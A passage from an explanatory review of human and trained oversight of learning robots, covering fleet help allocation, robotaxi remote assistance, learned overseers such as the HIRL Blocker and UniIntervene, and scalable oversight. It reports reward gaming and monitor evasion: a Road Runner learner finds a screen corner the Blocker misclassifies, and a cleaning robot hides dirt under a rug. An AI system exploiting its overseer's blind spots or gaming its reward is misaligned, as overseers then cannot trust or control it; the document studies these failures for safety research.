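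The team judges such methods by their **return on human effort**,

$$E\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_t r_t}{1+\sum_t h_t}\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of people, $N$ the number of robots, $r_t$ the fleet's total reward at step $t$ and $h_t$ the number of people helping at that step. The 1 prevents division by zero. Apart from that, this is the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person. It leaves out the time people spend on duty waiting for a call, which an employer also has to pay for. If a company doubled its staff and neither the reward nor the total helping time changed, the score would double.

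The main tests simulated 100 robots supervised by ten trained neural networks standing in for people. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the other methods, and its fleets completed more tasks during training. The team then tested the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, during which supervisors could only reset failed robots. The table gives the number of successes.

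| Help during training | Walking humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand manipulating a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Unfamiliar states first, then failed robots | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Random choice of robot | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Resets only | 0 | 33 | 70 |

Helping randomly chosen robots taught the hand more than C.U.R. did, with about the same total time spent helping. It taught the humanoid nearly as much, and the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The robot that most needs help now may not be the one whose correction teaches the policy most. Random choice also spreads corrections over more kinds of situations, which may be why it did well.

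Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. A single supervisor couldn't reset robots as fast as they failed, so many robots lay idle. For the two walking tasks, 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did, and ten, or one for every ten robots, gave the highest return on effort. That ratio is probably optimistic for people, because the simulated supervisors understood every situation instantly and moved between robots without delay, whereas people usually need a few seconds just to take over.

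In a test with four real arms and two people, C.U.R. only slightly outperformed the alternatives. The arms had to push a block to a target, and a person could often choose between several equally good pushes. Copies of a policy trained on such data may disagree even when each would do well, so the software sends people to robots that don't need them.

### Supervisors who do things differently

Conflicting actions become a bigger problem with more supervisors. If half of them steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that averages their actions drives straight into it. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training a network to give every possible action an energy $E(s,a)$, which is low for actions that people take in state $s$. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{-E(s,a)}$, so left and right can both be likely while straight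 ahead is not.

To measure how unfamiliar a state is, the software trains two such networks on different samples of the data and compares the resulting policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

$$D=E_{a\sim\pi_1}[E_2(s,a)-E_1(s,a)]+E_{a\sim\pi_2}[E_1(s,a)-E_2(s,a)].$$

If both networks favour left and right equally, $D$ is close to zero, and the robot doesn't ask for help. If each network favours actions that the other rates poorly, $D$ is large.

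In a simulated cube-stacking task with four different expert programs as supervisors, this method averaged 26.7 successes, compared with 7.0 for a version of Fleet-DAgger and none when help was assigned at random. With four real arms and two people, its return on human effort was 4.5 times that of the alternatives. But the method needs considerably more computing.

Datta and colleagues allow supervisors to have different habits but assume that each one is close to optimal. Differences in skill are harder to handle. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, one participant's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% of corrections. A fleet that gives all supervisors' corrections equal weight would spread that person's mistakes to every robot.

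### Predicting whom a person would help

Someone watching four robots can compare them and pick the one in most trouble, but this is much harder with 12. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) record which of four robots a person chooses to steer at each moment and train a network to predict those choices. When there are 12 robots, the network chooses which one the person steers.

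It gives each robot's state $s_i$ a score $\phi(s_i)$ and assumes that the person picks robot $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{\phi(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s_j)}}.$$

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person picks the first robot 61% of the time and the second 22%. The second robot may also be in trouble, but less urgently. A simpler method that sorts states into "helped" and "not helped" would learn that the second robot was fine whenever the person chose the first.

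The team tested this with a simulated operator and robots that had to cross rooms full of hazards in a video game. With 12 robots, the network picked the same robot as the operator's true scoring rule 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the simpler method. In a study with 12 people, participants did significantly better with the network's help than when they chose for themselves.

Swamy and colleagues note that their method can at best match the person's own judgement. If people tend to step in only after a setback, the network will also send them late. The scores can also go out of date as the robots learn. Whether a robot near a hazard needs help depends on how well it can now cope, so a network trained on last week's choices may keep sending the person to robots that no longer need them. Someone would occasionally have to go back to supervising a few robots unaided to provide fresh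 examples.

### Does demand fall as robots learn?

Intervention rates usually fall during training, as they did with HIL-SERL and in Gu and colleagues' screwdriver-bit session. Gu and colleagues published the trend for that task only, did not measure how much it varies between sessions, and left failed attempts out of the average. They caution that other changes over time could partly explain the trend.

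Over the whole session, the person controlled the robot for 3.69% of its movement and watched it the rest of the time, ready to take over. The actual fan-out was therefore one robot per person, not the 27 that dividing 100% by 3.69% would suggest.

The final policy's performance without help gives a better idea of what a fleet would need. It completed 80% of the task's milestones, which were picking up the bit and inserting it, so between four and eight of the 20 test attempts must have failed. If attempts take 32 seconds each and run back to back, a robot with this failure rate needs help every 80 to 160 seconds. If a rescue takes 30 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of about four to six, before allowing for overlapping calls. This also assumes that the robot always detects its failures.

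Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its late-2025 model $\pi_{0.6}$ with RECAP, a method that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Gu and colleagues describe RECAP as retraining the whole model offline, in phases. This makes staffing easier to plan, because a manager can measure how often a fixed version needs help before assigning more robots to each person. RL Token, a 2026 method, does learn online, by training a small policy and critic on top of a large pretrained policy that stays frozen.

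Fan-out may not rise even if the call rate falls, because robots tend to learn the common, simple cases first and the remaining calls are likely to take longer. If neglect time grows from 9 minutes to 36 while interaction time grows from 1 minute to 4, fan-out stays at ten.

New tasks and sites push demand up again. Suppose robots at a new site call at a rate $r$, and the rate halves every month as they learn. After six months, a fleet that stays where it is calls at $r/64$. But if the fleet doubles every month by opening new sites, half of its robots are always beginners, a quarter have one month's experience, and so on. The average rate then settles at

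$$\frac{r}{2}\left(1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\dots\right)=\frac{2r}{3}.$$

The fleet's average barely improves, even though every robot is learning fast. This is the pessimistic case, because robots that share a policy can bring much of what they have learned to a new site. How much carries over depends on how similar the sites are. Gu and colleagues tested only one type of robot on four tasks, with a separate training session for each task.

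### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Robotaxis are the best-documented large case of machines calling people for advice. The cars are not known to learn during the ride, so they provide evidence only about staffing and delay. Some companies use the answers for training later. Motional, for example, says routes its staff have reviewed can become training data.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Agents respond to whichever car sends the next request instead of watching particular cars, and Waymo says the exchange usually takes seconds. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

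*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes what seven American companies disclosed about such staff. None would reveal how often its vehicles receive help, so outsiders can't calculate the neglect time. But Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the help each ride receives. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides a week, so agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. The real figure must be lower, since agents also have idle time and other duties.

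Companies that disclosed their average one-way network delays reported about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. A car travelling at 19 metres per second, like the one in Tempe, covers almost 6 metres in 300 milliseconds. That would matter a great deal if the agents were steering, but they mostly give advice, and they take seconds to understand the scene, which is far longer than the network delay.

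The companies therefore try to make waiting safe. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says in its reply to the same inquiry that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent responds. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

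Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These are shares, so they don't show whether the total fell, or by how much. If the number of other requests stayed constant, the total fell by about 89%, but if other requests became more common, the total might not have fallen at all.

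Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Seventy agents would now cover about 60 cars each, but the company may well have hired more since February. For the same number of agents to serve five times as many cars, requests per car would have to fall by 80%, but the planned expansion includes new cities and countries where the cars have less experience.

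### A power cut and a school bus

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

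Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Planning for independent calls is weak here because pooling the agents doesn't help much when a large part of the fleet needs help at once. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis also blocked others. Agents may therefore have needed to free them in a particular order, which Fleet-DAgger's scores would miss because they treat each robot separately.

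Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as an early precaution and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Reducing the number of requests shortens the queue but also means that humans check fewer decisions. Zoox told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its staff are and can take robotaxis out of service or bring in more people. A company training a fleet of robots could similarly pause some of them whenever the queue gets too long.

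A prompt answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, and nobody was hurt. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the board that investigated the Tempe crash.

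The car had behaved correctly until it received the answer. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. The preliminary report doesn't explain the agent's mistake. Agents who answer calls from a pool have to judge a scene without having seen what led up to it, and pressure to answer quickly could make that harder. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy.

Remote workers may not be the main cause of such violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the US road safety regulator began examining whether a software fix had failed in 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school-bus incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The article does not mention remote assistance, and it is unclear how many of the incidents involved a remote worker.

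## Overseers that are themselves trained

A **trained overseer** is a model that learns from a person's interventions which robot actions to stop, and then overrides the robot when needed. If it took over the watching after a few hours, one person could look after many more learning robots. It could also watch at any speed, without the lapses in concentration that people have. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) describes failure alarms that learn from records of human interventions, but those only warn. A trained overseer also differs from debate and other kinds of assisted evaluation because it replaces the human judge instead of helping one.

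### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tried training an overseer in 2017 with a scheme called Human Intervention RL (HIRL). The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that supported the work, compared the human overseer to the safety driver in a self-driving car.

At every step, the person sees the state of the game and the action the learner is about to take. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of its normal reward. The software records each state and action, and whether the person blocked the action. A neural network called the Blocker then trains on these records until it performs well on examples it was not trained on. After that, the Blocker permanently replaces the person.

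Two of the researchers oversaw the learner for about 4.5 hours per game, with the games slowed down so they could react. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, the team made the Blocker stop any action that scored above a cautious threshold. Such a threshold can start very low and rise until the learner is free enough to master the game.

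Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm, so the team had to choose which events to treat as catastrophic. They chose entering the forbidden zone in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 of Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote. All of these are locally avoidable, meaning that a change of action just beforehand can prevent them, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games.

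The learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. HIRL prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the learners still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. At the lower rate, a robot arm acting ten times a second would still have an accident about every 17 minutes.

### Why the Blocker could not retire

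The team also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain by causing a catastrophe. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL learner in Pong still tried to enter the forbidden zone, including attempts that the Blocker prevented. They switched off further learning, the randomness in the learner's choices, or both.

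| How the learner chose actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Randomness can't be the main cause, because removing it while the learner was still learning increased the number of attempted catastrophes. Switching off learning reduced the attempts both with and without randomness, which strongly suggests that the learner was forgetting. Even after it had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. It still made 0.012 attempts per episode, so the Blocker had to prevent a catastrophe about once every 83 episodes, long after the learner had apparently learned to avoid them.

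### The corner of the screen

Reinforcement learners tend to exploit a flaw in Road Runner. By dying at the right moment, a learner can repeat part of Level 1, where it can earn more points than on the harder Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The learner now ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote.

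The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looks different from the rest of the game. The learner could find this error without information about the Blocker. It tried many ways of dying, the Blocker stopped the ones it detected, and training reinforced one that the Blocker missed. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies.

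The team then checked the 20,000 frames that the Blocker had trained on for errors, spent 20 minutes correcting labels, and retrained it. This reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So a few mislabelled examples had caused most of the remaining deaths, or at least had allowed the learner to find them.

Mislabelled examples are likely to be more common with real robots. People often take over only after a setback, so a model that copies their timing will learn to wait for a setback before intervening. It may also copy the poor corrections and hesitation that Teegavarapu et al. and *ROVE* describe.

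The Pong Blocker was much more robust. It stopped every catastrophe when the team used it on learners with other designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Trying a trained overseer on different learners like these is a good test, and robot engineers could run it in simulation or with worthless objects. But the danger in Pong is always in the same place on the screen, unlike most real dangers.

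### What it costs to train an overseer

The time a person spends is the time per judgement, $t_{\text{human}}$, multiplied by the number of observations they have to judge. Most observations are harmless, but the Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, $N_{\text{cat}}$. If the learner attempts one catastrophe in every $\rho$ observations, the person must judge $\rho N_{\text{cat}}$ observations, and the total time is

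$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

$$0.8\ \text{s}\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\ \text{s}\approx4.4\ \text{hours}.$$

After about 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly stopped trying to enter the zone, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the team had started with a learner that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

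$$0.8\ \text{s}\times100{,}000\times120=9.6\ \text{million s}\approx110\ \text{days}$$

of watching around the clock, or about 11 months of eight-hour shifts.

**The safer the learner is, the harder it is to train its overseer.** The overseer learns from examples of actions to block, and a competent policy produces hardly any, whereas a beginner produces many. The competent policy still needs an overseer, because its rare mistakes may be serious and further learning may bring old mistakes back. Faster learning can make the problem worse, since the learner may become safe before the person has collected enough examples.

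Blocking a learner's actions can reduce the number of examples available for training the overseer. In Space Invaders, after a person had blocked shots at the left barrier, the learner stayed to the left of it, where it received no penalties, and so hardly ever went under the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples under those two would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the player in the centre or on the right.

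The arithmetic is similar for a robot. Suppose an arm acts ten times a second and attempts something harmful once an hour, so $\rho$ is 36,000. A person watching in real time spends 0.1 seconds on each step and needs 120 hours to see 120 examples. If the arm attempts something harmful only once a week, seeing that many takes more than two years. Even 120 examples may be far too few. If an overseer catches all of 120 new dangers, the rule of three implies only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 40.

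### Causing failures on purpose

One solution is to stage the failures instead of waiting for them. Li and colleagues train their software for predicting and avoiding failures by having a person steer the robot into the kinds of failure it is likely to run into by itself. Recording these takes 10 to 20 minutes per task, and all the preparation, including demonstrations of the task and of recoveries, takes 30 to 60 minutes. In one task, the team treated an object as fragile and counted any collision with the wall as damage.

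If people stage failures to train the overseer, the amount of human labour needed hardly depends on how careful the learner is. But the overseer learns only about failures that somebody thought of, and it's hard to imagine anyone staging the one where the Road Runner player waits in the corner for the coyote.

Saunders and colleagues also suggested calling the person only when the learner nears a danger or enters unfamiliar territory. This would save a lot of time in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a learner may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. But the software that decides when to call would have to recognise every new danger, which is nearly as hard as blocking it.

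### Detecting lost progress

Much of the recent work on real robots automates a more routine part of the overseer's job, getting a stuck robot moving again. AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, uses fixed rules. When the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from a demonstrated path, the software may guide it back. If the arm advances less than 5 millimetres along the path in 20 steps while near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a perfect success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL did with human help.

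Fixed rules can hinder a policy as it improves. When AutoSERL's rules stayed active throughout training on a drawer-opening task, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then declined, partly because the software mistook small movements for being stuck. AutoSERL therefore normally turns its interventions off once the robot succeeds with little help.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, replaced the rules with a learned estimate of progress. They first trained a value function on recorded attempts. In successful ones, the target value rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in failed ones it stays at 0. During operation, the system predicts what the robot's next action will lead to and monitors whether the value, $V$, is still rising. It combines the last eight changes in value, $\Delta V$, into a risk score:

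$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^i\,(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}).$$

A network estimates $R_t$, and the software intervenes when the estimate is zero or higher. If the value rose by 0.005 per step, the robot would complete a task in 200 steps, and the software intervenes roughly when recent progress has been slower than that. If the value has stayed at 0.4 for eight steps, $R_t$ is about 0.017 and the software intervenes. If the value has reached 0.4 by rising 0.01 per step, $R_t$ is about −0.017 and the robot continues. Recent changes count most, but a slight dip after steady progress doesn't trigger an intervention.

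The software then searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier situations for the closest match to the current one. The memory pairs each situation with a better state that the robot reached soon afterwards. The state paired with the closest match becomes the goal, and a recovery policy moves the arm towards it for eight steps.

Deng and colleagues labelled the moments for intervention automatically, wherever the value in a recording declined, levelled off or suddenly dropped, so this overseer, unlike the Blocker, doesn't learn its timing from people. This avoids human inconsistency, but the overseer can't learn about dangers that a person noticed and the value function didn't reflect. *BEE* (2026) trains a correction model on human interventions, but that model learns how to correct the robot rather than when.

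### An overseer that learns alongside the robot

UniIntervene's overseer stays fixed while the policy changes. In October 2026, a team from the same university, including some of the same researchers, published a version that keeps learning. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, train a scheduler that chooses between three controllers:

- the policy that is still learning,
- a controller that guides the arm back to a demonstrated path,
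- a program that carries out a plan for the task, using estimates of where the objects are.

The scheduler uses a form of Q-learning. Its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for using either kind of help, so it learns to call on help only where that adds more to the task reward than the penalty subtracts. Everything the robot does, with or without help, goes into the policy's training data. As the policy improves, the scheduler has more reason to choose it.

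If the program works well from the start, the scheduler may keep using it and never detect that the policy has improved. The software therefore reserves periods in which the policy must act alone, and lengthens them if the arm makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. In a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate when tested alone rose from zero to 88%.

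Both studies used a UR7e arm, with a person ready to take over using a SpaceMouse. The June study's tasks were picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The October study replaced the eggplant and memory module tasks with ones using the ring and a USB plug. Human control is the share of training steps in which the person steered the arm.

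| | Success, June | Human control, June | Success, October | Human control, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | not tested | not tested | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | not tested | not tested | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In the June study, UniIntervene needed 57% less human control than HIL-SERL and succeeded in 88 of 100 test attempts, compared with 81 for HIL-SERL, a relative increase of 8.6%. That difference could easily be chance, and the two methods tied on success rate in the October study. The reduction in human control is much larger and appears in both studies.

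The size of that drop is uncertain, because how much people steer depends heavily on the operator and the conditions. With HIL-SERL, people steered for 30.5% of the whiteboard task in the June paper and 63.1% in the October paper. UniIntervene's figures for the whiteboard and tube tasks are the same in both papers, so the October study may have reused them.

UniIntervene++ succeeded in 269 of 300 test attempts, 18 more than either HIL-SERL or UniIntervene. In ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, the policy never learned the ring or towel task without the program. When the software chose between the three controllers with fixed probabilities instead of a learned scheduler, the success rate was 75% on the ring and 80% on the towel, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. These results suggest that learning when to intervene helped, but that having a competent program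 to intervene with mattered much more. The system therefore reduces how much people have to steer the robot, but they have to provide a suitable program for each task.

### What is left for the person

UniIntervene still relies on a person to take over when a situation is unsafe or unfamiliar. With UniIntervene++, people took over mostly early in training, when the policy entered unsafe states.

As in Gu and colleagues' screwdriver-bit session, the 0.8% figure for human control counts the time a person spent steering, not the time spent watching. In the ring task, the person steered for about 24 seconds, or 0.3% of the 131 minutes of training. Neither system can reliably alert a person to a new danger, so someone still has to watch each robot wherever an accident would matter.

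The person's remaining job is also harder, because the trained overseer handles the robot when it is stuck, which a person could have done without hurrying, and leaves the person with the rare emergencies. Bainbridge described this irony in 1983. With HIL-SERL, an operator who steers for half of the session at least stays alert and in practice.

On average, robots trained with UniIntervene++ were under automated or human control for 56% of training steps, compared with 54% under human control with HIL-SERL. Software provided nearly all of the help with UniIntervene++, which considerably reduces people's work when stalls are tedious but harmless.

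### When the robot goes somewhere new

A learning robot keeps reaching situations that were not in its overseer's training data. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives an example from a physical robot handling cups. The best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm. It caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts stopped before the robot reached any state that the monitor had learned about.

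Trial-and-error learning makes such gaps more dangerous. A fixed policy may never find a gap, but a learner whose reward favours the behaviour the overseer misses will eventually find it and keep returning to it. The learner had no reason to enter the forbidden zone in Pong, but in Road Runner it earned points by dying. A robot that earns more for finishing quickly has a similar incentive to take shortcuts near the edge of a table, so its overseer needs to be most reliable there.

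An overseer could treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) point out that a learned filter can confidently classify a risky new situation as safe. Their filter also tracks how uncertain its predictions are and steers the robot away from states where the uncertainty is too high. This should prevent some surprises, but it also limits exploration, as such overseers usually do.

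Updating the overseer with new labels is the more thorough remedy. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the learner's behaviour changes. UniIntervene++ updates its scheduler continuously, but from task rewards rather than human judgements, so it doesn't learn about harms that the reward leaves out.

### Shared blind spots

A trained overseer is useful only if it can detect something the learner missed. If its input is the learner's compressed version of the camera images, it can't distinguish two scenes that look the same after compression, however much data it trains on.

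*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tests how much this matters, using a simulated ball that has to get through a maze. A block stands somewhere in the maze and is visible only in the camera images. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. They compared three filters:

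| What the filter reads | Pairs judged correctly | Block collisions let through | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own representation | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| A representation trained for both planning and safety | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate representation trained only for safety | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's network had dropped the block from its representation, although the block was in the images. All three filters were calibrated to let through about 2% of dangerous actions overall, and they did. The filter that couldn't detect the block met this target only because it was stricter about other dangers. Tests of a trained overseer should therefore count misses separately for each kind of danger.

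The Blocker in HIRL uses its own network and receives larger, colour images, while the learners receive small grey ones. The scheduler in UniIntervene++ uses a frozen copy of the learner's own image-processing network. The scheduler also receives measurements of force and movement, which may reveal some of what the images miss, but Lin and colleagues don't test for shared blind spots. UniIntervene processes images separately from the policy, though both use the same two cameras.

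*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a monitor that reads the learner's internal representation can detect signs of failure before anything is visible in the scene. But engineers have to refit it for each policy, which is a serious drawback if the policy changes every few minutes. The safest arrangement is probably to use such a monitor for early warnings and an independent monitor for blocking.

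Independent networks don't help if the sensors miss the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A trained safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got too hot. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

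The extra sensor may be needed only during training. When Kim and colleagues trained the system to predict infrared images from colour ones, it lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. It often acted earlier than necessary because it still couldn't measure the temperature.

In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The team set each filter's threshold to limit spills to about 12%, and both the camera-only filter and one with a touch sensor let 14% of full bottles spill. The camera-only filter kept spills this low by blocking most tilts, including harmless ones. It allowed only 18% of tilts with an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

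### Wasted effort and harm

UniIntervene targets attempts that are safe but unproductive, which the paper describes as the main burden of human supervision. That may well be true of the hours people spend steering, but an overseer that detects lost progress won't necessarily prevent accidents.

An overseer that reacts to stalls will often be too late to stop a fast failure, just like a person who waits for a setback. It may also intervene when it shouldn't. For example, if the arm stops because someone has reached into its workspace, the value stays flat, and the overseer may try to get the arm moving again. The overseer's recovery movements therefore need safety limits at least as strict as the policy's.

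Even when used to monitor progress, these systems are limited by the accuracy of their value estimates. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that the reward model RoboReward is good at judging finished attempts but does worst at detecting regressions, when a robot undoes some of its progress.

Li and colleagues try to reduce harm directly. In simulation, their method cut the failures that needed human help by 43.6% on average, a smaller reduction than on real robots. Between 879 and 3,393 episodes per task still ended in such a failure during a million steps of training. Deng and colleagues found that a version of this method had a lower success rate than UniIntervene and needed more human control. However, their version recognised failures with an image classifier, whereas the original predicts the next few steps with a learned model of the surroundings. The comparison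 also doesn't show which system prevents more damage, because it measured success and human control.

The main results for UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ also don't include counts of collisions, broken objects or near misses. A fair test would count these separately from stalls and include tasks in which the quickest route to the reward passes close to something fragile. If a trained overseer did well on stalls but badly on accidents, the person responsible for the robot would then know to keep watching for accidents.

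## The argument for scalable oversight

Training an overseer is one way to make a limited amount of human judgement cover more robot behaviour. **Scalable oversight** is the wider search for methods that keep supervision reliable when people can't check everything a system does. The argument for it has four steps:

1. To supervise a system reliably, people have to judge its consequential actions, or a fair sample of them, before they do harm.
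2. Each human judgement takes a minimum amount of time and money.
3. Learning systems act faster than people can judge, in growing numbers, and in ways that are harder and harder to judge.
4. People will therefore directly supervise a shrinking share of what these systems do, so they need methods that stretch or assist their judgement.

Wiener made part of this argument in 1960. He allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but said they might not do so until long after the machine has finished its task. He wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with the machines' performance.

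### An office that looks clean

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans an office. The ideal measure of its work is how happy users would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that people can check quickly, such as whether any dirt is visible. But the robot can also get rid of visible dirt by pushing it under the rug.

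Amodei and colleagues proposed **semi-supervised reinforcement learning**, in which the robot receives its true reward for only a few attempts but has to do well on all of them. It would learn which easily observed signals predict the thorough evaluation. In one version, it would also choose which attempts people evaluate. They expect a cleaning robot trained this way not to hide dirt, because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the true reward. That seems right as long as the thorough evaluations sometimes include checking under the rug.

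In this original version, people can judge the work correctly, but doing so often is too expensive. Later descriptions added other difficulties. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, cites both the expense of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate, such as summaries of whole books. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that people often automate a task so that nobody has to watch it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines scalable oversight as supervising models whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's.

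For today's robots, the time supervision takes is usually a bigger problem than people's ability to judge the work. Given two hours, almost anyone can tell whether an office is clean, but two hours may not help someone check a mathematical proof they can't follow. Amodei and colleagues discuss speed separately, under safe exploration. A robot could ask a person to approve risky actions, but these may be too numerous or happen too fast for anyone to judge.

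### Seven hundred comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how far a small amount of judgement can go. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns to estimate a reward that explains these choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total estimated rewards in the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

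$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If the estimated rewards total 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, for example, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose clip 1. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the estimated reward at every step, including the vast majority that nobody has watched.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested learning from human comparisons on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, training nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a reward for backflips. Across the experiments, which included Atari games, people judged less than 1% of what the learner did. But the results from human comparisons on the robot tasks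 come from a single run each, and all the robots were simulated.

The comparisons have to continue during training. When the team collected them all at the beginning, the reward network captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. But the team could ask for comparisons less often as training went on, at a rate inversely proportional to the number of steps completed. Each doubling of the training run therefore adds about the same number of comparisons, and the share of the run that people judge keeps falling.

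People also can't compare what the clips don't show. The original tasks penalised large motor torques, but the team removed the penalties because the person judging can't see torque. On a real arm, excessive torque can damage the gears. The simulated hand only appeared to grasp objects because of a similar limitation.

### Helping the person judge

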